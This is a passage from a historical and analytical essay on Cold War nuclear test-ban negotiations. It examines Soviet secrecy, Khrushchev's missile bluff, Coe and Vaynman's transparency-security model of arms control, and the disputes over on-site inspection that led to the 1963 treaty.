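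Soviet officials could learn a good deal about the United States from its newspapers. Sergei Khrushchev recalls that intelligence services on both sides prized provincial papers, and that embassies subscribed to as many as they could. When an editorial in Iowa's *Des Moines Register* invited his father to compete in farming instead of arms, a translation was on his father's Kremlin desk the next day. An American reading the Soviet provincial press would have learned much less, because censors vetted it before publication.

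*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, discusses a 1951 CIA estimate of which side would gain more from a proposed census of American and Soviet armed forces, verified by inspectors. According to the paper's online appendix, the CIA expected both sides to pick up collateral intelligence on such things as economic conditions, the quality of weapons and the training of troops. It thought the United States would gain relatively more of this because the Soviet Union was so closed. It reached the opposite conclusion about atomic research, because Soviet spies then knew little about American work and detailed inspection would let Moscow "gain heavily".

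The estimate complicates the asymmetry. Inspectors learn most about what the host has kept secret, and the United States guarded its weapons laboratories closely even though its press was free. A treaty that opened laboratories might therefore have favoured Moscow. Under a test ban, however, inspectors would have gone to the site of a tremor and learned mainly about the surrounding territory, which would have favoured Washington.

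Weakness alone can make a government want secrecy, even in an open society. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain, which had a free press and an elected parliament, resisted inspection of land and air forces between the world wars. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The cabinet worried particularly about France, even though it was a friendly country. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and inspectors might have shown the French that Britain could do little to keep that promise.

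### Evidence that Khrushchev wanted to hide weakness

The asymmetry would have given a Soviet leader reason to fear exposure, but there is less direct evidence than one might expect that Khrushchev refused inspectors for that reason.

Khrushchev's remark to McCloy on 27 July 1961 is the closest thing to a contemporary statement of the fear. He was explaining why inspection must not come before disarmament. In the English translation he said, "You will see what we have and possibly think that you have less" than you thought, and that this would be a reason to abandon disarmament. Read literally, this means the Americans would find themselves behind and want to catch up. Given how few ICBMs he had, the sentence makes better sense as a slip for "we have less", whether the slip was his, the note-taker's or the translator's. But he was keeping up a bluff in front of an American envoy, so he also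 had good reason to say what the translation records. The remark shows that he expected inspectors' findings to change American policy, but not which finding he had in mind.

Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, talked with Khrushchev for about five hours on 25 July 1962, shortly before leaving his post. Thompson's telegrams, which the State Department has published, report that Khrushchev repeatedly brought up the U-2 and American curiosity about his rocket bases. On 28 July, Thompson wrote from Copenhagen on his way home that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, "but probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness." He expected Khrushchev to accept no more than one or two inspections a year under a test ban, and probably none.

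Thompson knew Khrushchev well, and his forecast about inspections was nearly right. But his judgment about weakness, which he qualified with "probably," is still an inference, because Khrushchev never admits it in Thompson's account of the conversation. Other American officials emphasized different motives. According to a top-secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote, Moscow mainly feared revealing targets and so improving an American strike on its forces. The paper's second-ranked reason was the Soviet leaders' objection to any authority on their territory that they did not control.

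Sergei Khrushchev writes that his father, Nikita, rejected the Open Skies plan of 1955 because American flights would have revealed how much weaker the Soviet Union was, which might have prompted a preventive strike. He says his father opposed inspections in later years for the same reason. He also says that when Kennedy suggested a joint lunar flight at the Vienna summit in June 1961, his father gave no reply because he thought working together might let the Americans find out how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

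This is useful testimony from someone who talked to Khrushchev about missiles at home. But it is also a loyal son's recollection more than thirty years later, and his sentence about inspections is general and does not mention the test ban. The moon story makes his account somewhat more persuasive. A fear of revealing weakness would explain Khrushchev's silence better than a general dislike of foreign inspectors, since nobody was proposing to send inspectors around the Soviet Union to look for a moon rocket.

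Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths warned in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (1965) that such motives are hard to establish. Writing for the American disarmament agency soon after Khrushchev's fall, they pointed out that scholars could eventually interview American policymakers but had to infer Soviet motives from circumstantial evidence. Thompson and Sergei Khrushchev, however, had dealt with Nikita Khrushchev in person. Their agreement makes it likely that he feared exposure of Soviet weakness, though it does not establish how much that fear influenced any particular decision.

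### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman modeled the general problem mathematically to find out why governments so rarely agree to limit their arms, even though a deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race. They call the problem the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that the access one side needs to check compliance may also reveal things it could exploit.

In the model, state A does the monitoring and state B may secretly build up its arms. In each round they divide disputed issues worth a total of 1. Both value each round less than the one before, by a factor δ, so all rounds together are worth 1/(1 − δ). A can offer B a share or take a costly action (a war, a limited strike or an arms build-up of its own). B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs B an amount k and has a probability λ of producing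 the new arms in that round.

If B invests, A detects this with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring than when A has to rely on its own spies and aircraft. A may miss an investment but never detects one that did not happen. The model's main novelty is that B chooses how easily A can observe its arming. B faces a trade-off because opening up may also help A and hurt B in a conflict.

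Coe and Vaynman first suppose that openness has no such effect. In their model, distrust alone then cannot prevent a deal. However strongly B is tempted to cheat, it can open itself up to inspection until cheating is too likely to be caught, and both sides save the cost of arming.

Once openness helps A in a conflict, a deal with inspection has to meet two conditions. One is that B must not want to cheat:

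$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W_n^B - V_p^B]$$

The left side is what B risks by cheating. *S* is the value the deal adds for both sides together, all of which A could in principle give to B as a reward for keeping the deal. B loses the reward if the new arms appear or if A detects the investment before they do. The right side is what B hopes to gain, which is the difference between its prospects once it has the new arms (*Wₙᴮ*) and its prospects if A punishes it (*Vₚᴮ*), allowing for the chance of success and the cost. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes the condition easier to meet. The condition therefore sets a minimum level of openness.

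The other condition is that A must not prefer to exploit what it has learned:

$$1 + \delta W_o^A - k + \delta\,[\lambda W_n^B + (1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

Here *Wₒᴬ* is what A can expect from a conflict while B is open, and it rises as inspectors see more. The rest of the left side is the current round and what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and then arming. If the total exceeds what there is to share, no division can keep both A and B in the deal. This condition sets a maximum level of openness, and an agreement with inspection is possible only if the minimum A requires is no higher. Otherwise, any inspection that would satisfy A is too dangerous for B.

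In the launcher example, the weaker side loses another 0.96 of a launcher in an attack for every place that inspectors reveal, so *Wₒᴬ* rises steeply and the maximum is low. For a side with 200 launchers, *Wₒᴬ* hardly changes. The condition also covers much more than a first strike, because A's costly action may only be building more missiles.

The model also shows why refusing inspection need not mean that a state is hiding weapons. When there is no deal, both sides know that B is arming, but B stays closed to avoid doing worse in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of hidden weapons. The sites Iraq was most anxious to protect included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to help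 his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

The outcome of 1963 fits the model fairly well. The three powers banned the tests that the West believed it could detect with its own instruments, and failed to agree on underground tests, for which the West wanted inspectors. The numbers proposed that winter, seven inspections a year by Washington and two or three by Khrushchev, were bargaining positions, although they look like a minimum set above a maximum. Nobody had calculated that six inspections would fail to deter cheating or that four would expose the Soviet Union to attack, and Khrushchev's maximum fell to zero by July without any comparable change in what an inspector could see.

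The model also leaves out Khrushchev's bluff, because it assumes that both sides know how well each would do in a conflict and that only B's current investment is hidden. In 1961 the Americans had badly overestimated Soviet strength, and Khrushchev wanted them to keep doing so. The model therefore captures the danger of revealing targets better than the danger of revealing weakness. One can add the bluff by treating its exposure as an improvement in A's prospects, but the model then doesn't explain why A believed the bluff or what would make A stop believing it.

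Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the negotiations between the world wars and the superpowers' talks. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles and bombers on each side, with extensive on-site inspection. Moscow refused the inspectors, and American officials privately concluded that they would not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By the time of SALT I, the first agreement limiting the two sides' long-range nuclear weapons, American satellites could count launchers reliably, so Washington dropped its demand for inspectors. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could not see the missiles inside. This supports the theory, but the balance of forces had also changed. Coe and Vaynman note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which gave it a reason to refuse whatever the inspection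 arrangements.

Earlier scholars had given more weight to domestic politics, arguing that hawks in each capital blocked agreements by demanding more verification than the other side would accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks could do so only because inspection was dangerous. Otherwise both governments could have agreed to as much inspection as the most suspicious faction wanted. This reply holds for people who opposed a treaty because they feared cheating, but not for those who wanted to go on testing, since no amount of inspection would have satisfied them.

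Vaynman's later work looks at other influences on arms control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how cooperation changes when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to a New Books Network summary (2026), that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. Both studies extend the research that produced the model, which Vaynman co-developed, so they are not independent tests of it.

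### A wasting asset

Thompson argued against secrecy in a conversation with Khrushchev on 25 July 1962, calling it a "wasting asset", one that loses value over time. He mentioned Telstar, a communications satellite the United States had launched that month, as evidence that the world was shrinking. He also said that people naturally fear what they do not know, so Soviet secrecy led the American military to prepare for threats that might not exist. Khrushchev conceded that his side might have attached too much importance to secrecy, but said that the American military was obsessed with acquiring more and more information.

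The missile gap is strong evidence for Thompson's second point. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. They count secrecy and deceptive announcements among the causes of the American misjudgment, along with poor intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of Soviet missile tests. Sergei Khrushchev agrees that his father's boasts helped American generals get money. His further claim that the CIA must have known the truth goes too far, since Parkinson and Potter describe an agency that could not find a single launch site. The bluff therefore helped create the American superiority that made exposure so dangerous.

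Khrushchev would not necessarily have been better off admitting the truth. If he had announced in 1960 that he had four launchers, the Americans might have built fewer missiles over the following decade. Thompson was thinking about that long run, but Khrushchev first had to get through the next two years with a force the Americans could have destroyed in an afternoon.

By then the secret was already getting out. American Corona reconnaissance satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since August 1960, and in September 1961 a new American estimate put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at only 10 to 25. On 21 October the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so solid that Washington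 had to accept Soviet boasts. Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap had favoured the United States all along, and that revealing this exposed Khrushchev's deception as the Berlin crisis neared its peak.

The satellites disproved the exaggerated total before they had found every site. Parkinson and Potter write that American analysts did not firmly identify the SS-6 complex at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, until a satellite photographed it in 1962. Hiding places may have been even more useful after the bluff failed, because the Americans now knew roughly how few launchers they had to look for.

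Khrushchev's remarks to Thompson are mixed evidence of how much the Soviet Union had left to hide. He said that rocket bases could be camouflaged like anything else. His people had shown him photographs, which Thompson took to be from satellites, of airfields, factories and even individual planes. He observed that such pictures did not reveal what the planes were for or what the factories made, and that a country could always conceal the essential information. An inspector on the ground might have found out some of those things. Later in the conversation, while rejecting an American plan to open the country to inspectors zone by zone, Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all.

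Khrushchev also objected that the Americans could not check a 30 per cent cut in missiles without knowing the original number, so even a modest reduction would force him to reveal his total. McCloy had used the same reasoning a year earlier to argue for inspection.

Thompson suggested making use of the leak in his telegram from Copenhagen. He wrote that once the Berlin dispute had eased, Washington might make progress on disarmament by letting Khrushchev know what American intelligence could do. If Khrushchev understood how much the United States could already see, he would have less reason to keep inspectors out.

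According to his son, Khrushchev came to see less need for secrecy as the Soviet missile force grew. By 1963 the Soviet Union had deployed several dozen R-16s, a newer ICBM, and Khrushchev thought these were enough to deter an attack. He also thought that everyone would be better off if the Americans knew about them, and that satellites had left little secrecy to protect. This change of mind is consistent with his offer of two or three inspections in the winter of 1962–63, but not with his refusal of any inspection in July 1963, when he had about 91 launchers and less weakness to hide than at any time since the talks began.

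## The Western case for inspection, and how secrecy shaped each side's demands

The West argued for inspection because the secrecy that hid Khrushchev's missiles could also have hidden a nuclear test. McCloy raised this problem with Khrushchev on 26 July 1961, while the moratorium on testing still held. According to the *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, he said that the Americans did not know whether the Soviet Union was testing. They had heard of large explosions there but could not tell whether they were nuclear. The United States was not conducting tests, he said, "since we cannot keep them a secret". He argued that the balance would hold if neither country tested, but that the Soviet Union might gain if it tested alone, and that the United States could not tolerate that uncertainty for long.

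Khrushchev replied that his conscience was clear and that his country could not keep such things secret either. He said a secret test "would become known not today, but tomorrow", but did not explain who would reveal it.

### Open and closed societies

McCloy's remark supports a stronger argument than the one he made, which is that a test ban without inspection would give an advantage to whichever government was better at silencing its own citizens. An American president who wanted to test in secret would need Congress to vote the money, contractors to dig the shaft, and scientists to build the device and read the instruments. Any of them could tell a newspaper, which could print the story. A Soviet leader would need engineers and scientists too, but they could not publish what they knew, and neither the press nor the legislature would investigate. American society would therefore help to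 enforce the treaty on its own government, while the Soviet government would face no comparable check.

A hypothetical example shows why the West wanted inspectors even though they would visit both countries. Suppose leaks alone had a 90 per cent chance of exposing a secret American test and a 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret Soviet one, and inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of exposing any test that did not leak. Inspection would raise the risk of exposure from 90 to 93 per cent for the American test and from 10 to 37 per cent for the Soviet one, an increase nine times as large. Inspection was therefore most useful to the West in the Soviet Union, where it would also expose the most secrets.

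American behaviour in January 1959 gives the argument some support. The administration gave the Soviet delegation the seismic findings from the previous autumn's tests, although they were bad news for officials who wanted a treaty. Jacobson and Stein explain that Washington could not have suppressed the findings, because many seismic records were public and scientists and politicians who opposed a ban could have leaked them through Congress.

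McCloy still overstated how open his country was. The U-2 flew over the Soviet Union for nearly four years before the American public learned of the flights, when one was shot down in 1960. In August and September 1958 the US Navy secretly exploded three nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic, and newspapers did not report the tests until March 1959. A secret American test would probably have become public, but perhaps not soon.

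Later events make Khrushchev's claim look much weaker. The Soviet Union resumed testing five weeks after the conversation, and Kennedy's senior arms control advisers met on 22 November 1961 to discuss the consequences. According to the minutes, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Scoville told them that Moscow had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and that the heavy build-up in the north had probably started in July. Khrushchev had denied secret tests, not secret preparations, so his denial may have been true. But preparations on that scale were probably under way while he was assuring McCloy that such things soon became known, and American officials were still estimating the dates in November.

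Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, worried most that the Soviet Union could obey a test ban for several years while it prepared another series, then start testing again. Stelle suggested that the United States prepare as well. Seaborg thought this was not feasible, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, agreed that it would be difficult for the country to prepare for something it had promised by treaty not to do. If they were right, the Soviet Union, as a closed society, would have an advantage even while it kept the treaty.

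### The Senate's need for assurance

Openness also limited what American negotiators could concede, since a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Burr and Montford write that Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have settled for an "imperfect" system that gave enough incentive not to cheat. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. Khrushchev faced pressure from weapons designers to test, as he told McCloy, but had no legislature that might vote a treaty down.

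At the November 1961 meeting, Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, asked whether the United States would sign the Western draft treaty if Moscow accepted it the following week. He said that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, could not be told to sign, because the administration had not consulted Congress enough since the Soviet tests and had no assurance that Congress would ratify the treaty or pay for it. When the Geneva talks resumed, Arthur Dean still stood by that draft, while Tsarapkin offered a new four-paragraph Soviet treaty without inspections, according to Time's *Foreign Relations Ho Hum*. For a while, Washington was defending terms it was not ready to sign. This lends some weight to Tsarapkin's later charge that the West did not want an agreement, although the minutes show officials reacting to the Soviet tests rather than looking for a pretext to avoid one.

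In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December 1962, Kennedy (1963) called inspections essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but because a reliable agreement depended on them. He thought that ignorance fed fear and suspicion between the two systems and that peaceful relations needed assurance, so he saw secrecy as part of the problem a treaty should solve.

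### How demands for access confirmed Soviet fears

The less Western governments could learn about the Soviet Union from outside, the more access they wanted inside it. But broader requests looked more like intelligence gathering, which gave Moscow another reason to keep the country closed.

In 1959 James Wadsworth, the American delegate, reported new seismic data showing that earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion were about twice as common as the experts had thought. On these figures, Jacobson and Stein explain, the planned network would identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, instead of five, unless the parties added stations and inspections. Tsarapkin charged that the Americans had introduced the data to justify sending ten times as many inspection groups. Wadsworth had offered no definite proposal for dealing with the figures, so Moscow could assume the worst.

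Seaborg suggested amending the treaty to forbid preparing for tests, which would have required even deeper access. Inspectors would have had to look into test ranges, and probably weapons laboratories, even when there was no tremor to investigate. Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, observed that the need to inspect preparations might lead Washington to combine the test talks with disarmament. Khrushchev had insisted in July on combining them, for the opposite reason.

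Moscow also had grounds to suspect that Washington valued access for its own sake. Burr and Montford find that American thinking about inspection owed much to the belief that it would open Soviet society to "qualified observers", as Eisenhower put it in early 1959. He may not have meant spies, and could have wanted openness for the sake of peace, since a country that foreigners can visit and understand is less alarming to its rivals. But this aim went beyond checking for nuclear tests, and the Soviet government had reason to resist it because it depended on foreigners' ignorance.

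McCloy doubted that a voluntary gesture would help. He told Khrushchev that the United States could show Soviet visitors its test ranges, but that Khrushchev might then say the Americans had started preparing a test the day after the visitors left.

### Foreign staff at the control posts

The Soviet draft of late 1958 would have staffed each control post with citizens of the host country and one "controller" from the other side. Moscow had raised its offer by February 1959, when the newspaper report *Deadlock at Geneva* put it at four or five foreign supervisors per station. The Spectator (1959) gave the figure as five in a post of thirty and said the West wanted at least ten. It thought the two sides should be able to bridge this gap.

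Because the posts were permanent, their foreign staff would have lived in the Soviet Union all year, whereas an inspection team would have gone home. Time magazine described a later Western plan for 180 posts worldwide, with 19 in the Soviet Union and 16 on American territory. Under that plan, the Soviet Union would have had 19 resident foreigners with one at each post, 95 with five, or 190 with ten.

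The West wanted foreigners in the posts because a host's own technicians could falsify or withhold a reading. One objection was that few trained scientists would agree to spend a Siberian winter watching instruments. The Spectator answered that the machines were simple and that semi-skilled men could work them. If so, the foreigners' independence mattered more than their scientific skill. They would be there largely to watch their hosts, which was reasonable if the hosts might cheat but would hardly have reassured a government that feared observation.

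Britain tried to soften the arrangement by including neutral staff. R. Allan, answering for the Foreign Office in the House of Commons, said that British proposals would give neutral nationals a considerable share of the places, while the Soviet proposals would exclude them (Hansard, 1959). In non-nuclear countries, the Western plan gave one third of the jobs to Americans and Britons, one third to Soviet citizens and one third to neutrals. The Soviet Union wanted host-country staff there too, which suggests that it was defending a general principle about sovereignty as well as trying to protect particular Soviet sites.

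### The veto and the right to demand a visit

Moscow also wanted to be able to stop an inspection. Its 1958 draft required the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States to agree on every important decision the control organisation took. If a country refused to let inspectors investigate, the control commission could only report the disagreement to the treaty's parties and to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had another veto. The Western powers wanted most decisions either to follow automatically from technical criteria or to be made by some form of majority vote. In Jacobson and Stein's summary, the West feared an organisation that the East could obstruct, while the East feared one that the West could use against it.

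The negotiators made some progress. In December 1958 the British delegate, Ormsby Gore, assured Tsarapkin that the organisation's chief administrator could not start an inspection of a doubtful underground event without a specific instruction from the commission. According to the press report *A-Test Ban Treaty*, the three powers agreed a year later that each would have a veto in the preparatory commission, which was to begin work as soon as they signed a treaty. The West could easily grant this veto because it would not have stopped inspectors from visiting the site of a suspected test.

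Moscow eventually dropped its demand for a veto over inspections, although it later returned to the idea with its troika proposal. A small fixed quota gave it some of the same protection, because it could still limit how often inspectors came after letting another government choose where they went.

The West insisted on being able to start an inspection itself because a country with no duty to admit inspectors could cheat, refuse them, and go on claiming to be innocent. Godber made this argument on 29 May 1962, as recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Full Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962). The other parties could not prove their case, so if they abandoned the treaty they would be blamed for wrecking it. Godber wanted a refusal to count as a breach. He reminded Tsarapkin that a moral obligation not to test had not lasted through 1961.

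Tsarapkin had recently avoided the problem. When the British asked whether the Soviet Union agreed that a treaty must provide for suspicious events, he replied that if they meant secret explosions, there would be none after the parties had signed.

By then the Western position had also changed. Dean said that earlier proposals had always given the other nuclear side an unquestioned right to initiate an inspection. He was now ready to discuss letting the scientific commission in the eight-nation memorandum decide when to call for one. This answered part of the Soviet complaint, since Washington would no longer choose each place, but it did not let Moscow refuse an inspection.

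### Inspections outside earthquake zones

Khrushchev found another way to limit access in his letter of 19 December 1962, which implied that inspectors should visit only seismic areas, where earthquakes are common. A secretive state would then know in advance which regions foreigners might enter, and could keep its most sensitive work elsewhere and the rest of the country closed.

Kennedy accepted that most doubtful tremors would come from seismic areas. But he argued that an unidentified tremor in a place that seldom had earthquakes would be "highly suspicious", and he wanted the right to use one of the year's inspections there. The Soviet Union would have the same right in the United States. He anticipated the objection that such a tremor might occur near a highly sensitive defence installation, and called this a real but unlikely problem that the two governments could find some way to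 handle.

Kennedy had the better argument about treaty design. Under a rule that closes whole regions to inspectors, a cheat knows where to test. The rule would have harmed the West less than that suggests, however, because a tremor in a seismically quiet region would cause suspicion without any visit, as Tsarapkin had said of the Gnome explosion in New Mexico. An inspector there would mainly have helped to turn suspicion into proof. The West cared about the difference because, as Godber argued, a government that left the treaty on suspicion alone would look like the guilty party.

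### Did the West ask for more than it needed?

Washington's standard figure of 20 inspections a year relied on the mistaken data of 1959. According to Burr and Montford, Washington also based it on the idea of sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. That rule gives 20 inspections for 100 events, but only 10 to 15 for the 50 to 75 events that Dean estimated in August 1962. The number therefore depended heavily on uncertain seismology, and the choice of 20 per cent needed a separate argument about how much risk would deter a cheat.

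Some members of the American government, including Herter and McCloy, were prepared to accept less. McCloy told Khrushchev that he was looking for a solution that would not require a full network of posts and full-scale inspection. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, saw some risk in the American position on inspections but thought the country would run a greater risk without a treaty. Washington reduced its demands in 1962, which also showed that its earlier ones had exceeded what the later science required.

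Part of the Western reply was that nobody could have known in January 1959 that the new data were wrong. Tsarapkin at first refused an American proposal for a technical group to examine them. Negotiators also had to consider that if they asked for too little inspection, they might not discover the mistake until the Soviet Union had completed tests that the United States had given up.

Godber added that the West had already compromised. It had moved from the idea of inspecting every unidentified event towards the Soviet preference for inspecting very few, and had made concessions on the number of posts. After its reversal of November 1961, Moscow was asking the West to meet it halfway between that compromise and nothing. This is a fair complaint about Soviet bargaining, though it does not show that the Western numbers were right. The critics' evidence weakens the case for as many inspections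 as the West wanted. It does much less to weaken the case for having some, because no instrument of the time could reliably identify every underground test from a distance.

### Instruments in place of visitors

A black box would have given the West better data without a permanent foreign staff. It would have recorded ground motion at one site the host had approved, whereas an inspector would have had to go wherever the latest suspicious tremor had occurred. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the box would have raised the chance of detecting a violation while giving the other side very little extra information to exploit in a conflict.

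Khrushchev suggested three locations for such stations. Kennedy objected that all three were outside the most seismically active areas. Stations there would help detect tremors, but he doubted they would be as useful for showing that some suspicious tremors were earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, in Soviet Central Asia. Stations in northern Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil.

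He also wanted American or international observers to visit the boxes periodically with portable seismometers and set these on the stations' pedestals. Equipment meant to replace visits would therefore still require some, since a government that distrusted the host could not fully trust a box in the host's keeping. These visits would have been limited to a few known places. Khrushchev was more flexible about where to put instruments than about letting people in. On 7 January 1963 he agreed to move two of the stations to suit Kennedy, but in the same letter he repeated that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he would allow a few visits only for the sake of an agreement.

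National means suited a secretive state better still, since nobody would enter the country and the state would control what information left. As Dean described Tsarapkin's position in May 1962, each country's stations would report on events in other countries but not on natural events in their own, and each network would decide which data were suspicious enough to send to the international commission. The Soviet Union could thus have withheld records of its own earthquakes, which would have helped foreign seismologists learn to tell a Soviet earthquake from a Soviet bomb.

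For the West, national means of detection had a serious weakness underground but a much smaller one elsewhere, because tests in the open send evidence across borders. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the 1958 experts, notes that instruments could detect even small explosions under the oceans at distances of up to 10,000 kilometres. Pressure waves alone could mislead, because meteors and volcanoes sometimes produce similar signals, but radioactive debris could show that an explosion was nuclear, and a country could collect it without the tester's permission.

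### A ban that let everyone stay at home

The three-environment ban used this difference by leaving out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. In a television address on 26 July 1963, quoted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy told Americans that the treaty prohibited "only those tests that we ourselves can police". It required no control posts, on-site inspection or international body.

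Neither government had always liked the idea of banning atmospheric tests without international controls. At the November 1961 meeting, soon after the Soviet test series, Rusk proposed that the United States should not repeat its earlier offer of such a ban, and should refuse if Moscow offered one. Nobody disagreed. Khrushchev wanted a moratorium on underground explosions as well. In a letter of 28 September 1962, he welcomed what he took to be Kennedy's agreement that one would accompany the treaty. Kennedy read the passage aloud to advisers the next day, in a conversation transcribed in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. The moratorium would have brought back the problem McCloy had described, because neither side could have checked whether the other was keeping its promise not to test underground. The 1963 treaty contained no such promise.

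Inspection still came up in the Senate's ratification debate that September, when Vance Hartke of Indiana said many people believed that the Russians would test secretly because there would be no on-site inspections. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that the argument over inspections had concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not cover. He called the treaty "self-policing", according to the Congressional Record's *Mr. Fulbright. The On-Site Inspections* (1963). He conceded that very small tests might escape notice but said they would not affect the balance of power. He added that the director of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and McNamara were satisfied that American instruments could detect any significant violation.

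The Joint Chiefs gave their support on the condition that the United States keep testing and expand its own means of monitoring the treaty, and Kennedy's administration agreed. Burr and Montford write that the treaty then helped make underground nuclear tests routine.

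## Whether test-ban inspectors could have spied

No test-ban inspections took place in these years, so what inspectors would have seen must be inferred from the rules the West wanted. American documents from the period show some of what officials hoped to learn, and later inspections in Iraq gave some support to Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would spy.

### The safeguards Washington offered

Kennedy gave his fullest assurance in a letter to Khrushchev on 28 December 1962, saying he would accept "any reasonable provision" against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. He cited a statement by Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, which required that inspectors be able to satisfy themselves that they had reached the right place and be free to search the limited area around it. Kennedy also promised to keep inspection separate from any American wish for "other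 types of information about the Soviet Union". He added that he was not sure he fully understood why the subject was so difficult for Khrushchev.

Conceding the journey was sensible. Kamchatka is about 6,800 kilometres from Moscow by air. An inspector who could see ten kilometres to either side would look down on some 136,000 square kilometres of Soviet territory, about 270 times the area his team would search. The host could prevent nearly all of this observation by covering the windows, and the inspectors would lose nothing they needed, because they could fix their position when they landed.

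Inspectors had to be able to look around at the site itself, and Kennedy had offered only to work something out if a tremor occurred at a sensitive defence installation. On 13 March 1963 Stelle proposed a rule, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963). Under his proposal, the host could exclude the installation from the search if it sent the requesting country and the international commission a report explaining why. The requesting country could then search the rest of the area, or cancel the inspection without losing one of its seven for the year. If the host abused the exclusion, the other side could withdraw from the treaty.

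This would have protected whatever was inside the installation but not kept its existence secret, because the host had to report it. Cancelled inspections did not count against the quota, so the Americans could call for an inspection, learn from the Soviet report that the area contained something sensitive, cancel, and use the same inspection somewhere else. Stelle mentioned no limit on how often they could do this, although each request needed a tremor to justify it. The negotiators could have closed the loophole by counting cancelled inspections.

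Escorts were a better safeguard, since the host could send one observer for every inspector. But the team would bring its own instruments, and Stelle did not mention any right for the host to examine them first. An escort can more easily see where an inspector points a camera than tell what a foreign receiver is recording.

Foreigners would have entered the Soviet Union more often to service the black boxes than to carry out inspections. Technicians could have visited each of the seven stations up to eight times a year, for a total of 56 visits, to maintain the sealed equipment and collect its data. But they would always have gone to the same seven places, and Moscow could have kept its secrets elsewhere.

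According to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Western delegates argued in 1962 that compromises with Moscow since 1958 had added so many safeguards to their system that it had "no potential whatsoever" for Western intelligence operations inside the Soviet Union. Kennedy's letter and Stelle's rule are hard to reconcile with this claim, because a treaty would not need a procedure for excluding sensitive installations if inspectors could learn nothing from them.

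### Numbers before rules

Stelle was trying to answer a question Rusk had asked at a news conference the previous Friday. Rusk said the two sides were arguing about the number of inspections without having settled "the number of what?" Washington's figure of seven depended on the arrangements Stelle described. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy would have considered six or even five inspections if the two sides had agreed on how to carry them out.

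On 1 April the United States and Britain submitted a memorandum on their position, and a week later the Czechoslovak delegate, Kurka, rejected it. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1963), he said that discussing the technical details was "academic" until the parties had agreed on a quota, and would deceive the public by creating the illusion of serious negotiations. He considered the number of inspections a purely political question and accused the West of using science to avoid it.

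Moscow wanted to settle the number of inspections before the rules, because otherwise it would have accepted detailed rules for inspectors while Washington could still argue about how many visits to allow. Washington wanted to settle the rules first because, if it had already agreed to three visits, it might have found later that the host could steer inspectors away from anything suspicious. As a result, the two sides never seriously bargained over safeguards against spying. Stelle's terms were an opening offer, and nobody knows which of their weaknesses the West would have agreed to correct.

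### The zonal plan

The United States had proposed a different way of limiting exposure in its April 1962 outline of a treaty on general disarmament. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons each zone contained, without saying exactly where they were. The other side would then choose some of the zones for inspection. Because a country that hid missiles in any zone would risk having that zone chosen next, inspectors could check its declaration by sampling. More zones would open to inspection as the countries gave up more of their weapons.

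On 25 July 1962, Thompson defended the plan in a conversation with Khrushchev that the State Department has published. He said the plan was a serious effort to accommodate Soviet secrecy and met the Soviet demand for inspection in proportion to disarmament. If the first stage cut weapons by 30 per cent, inspectors could enter only 30 per cent of the zones.

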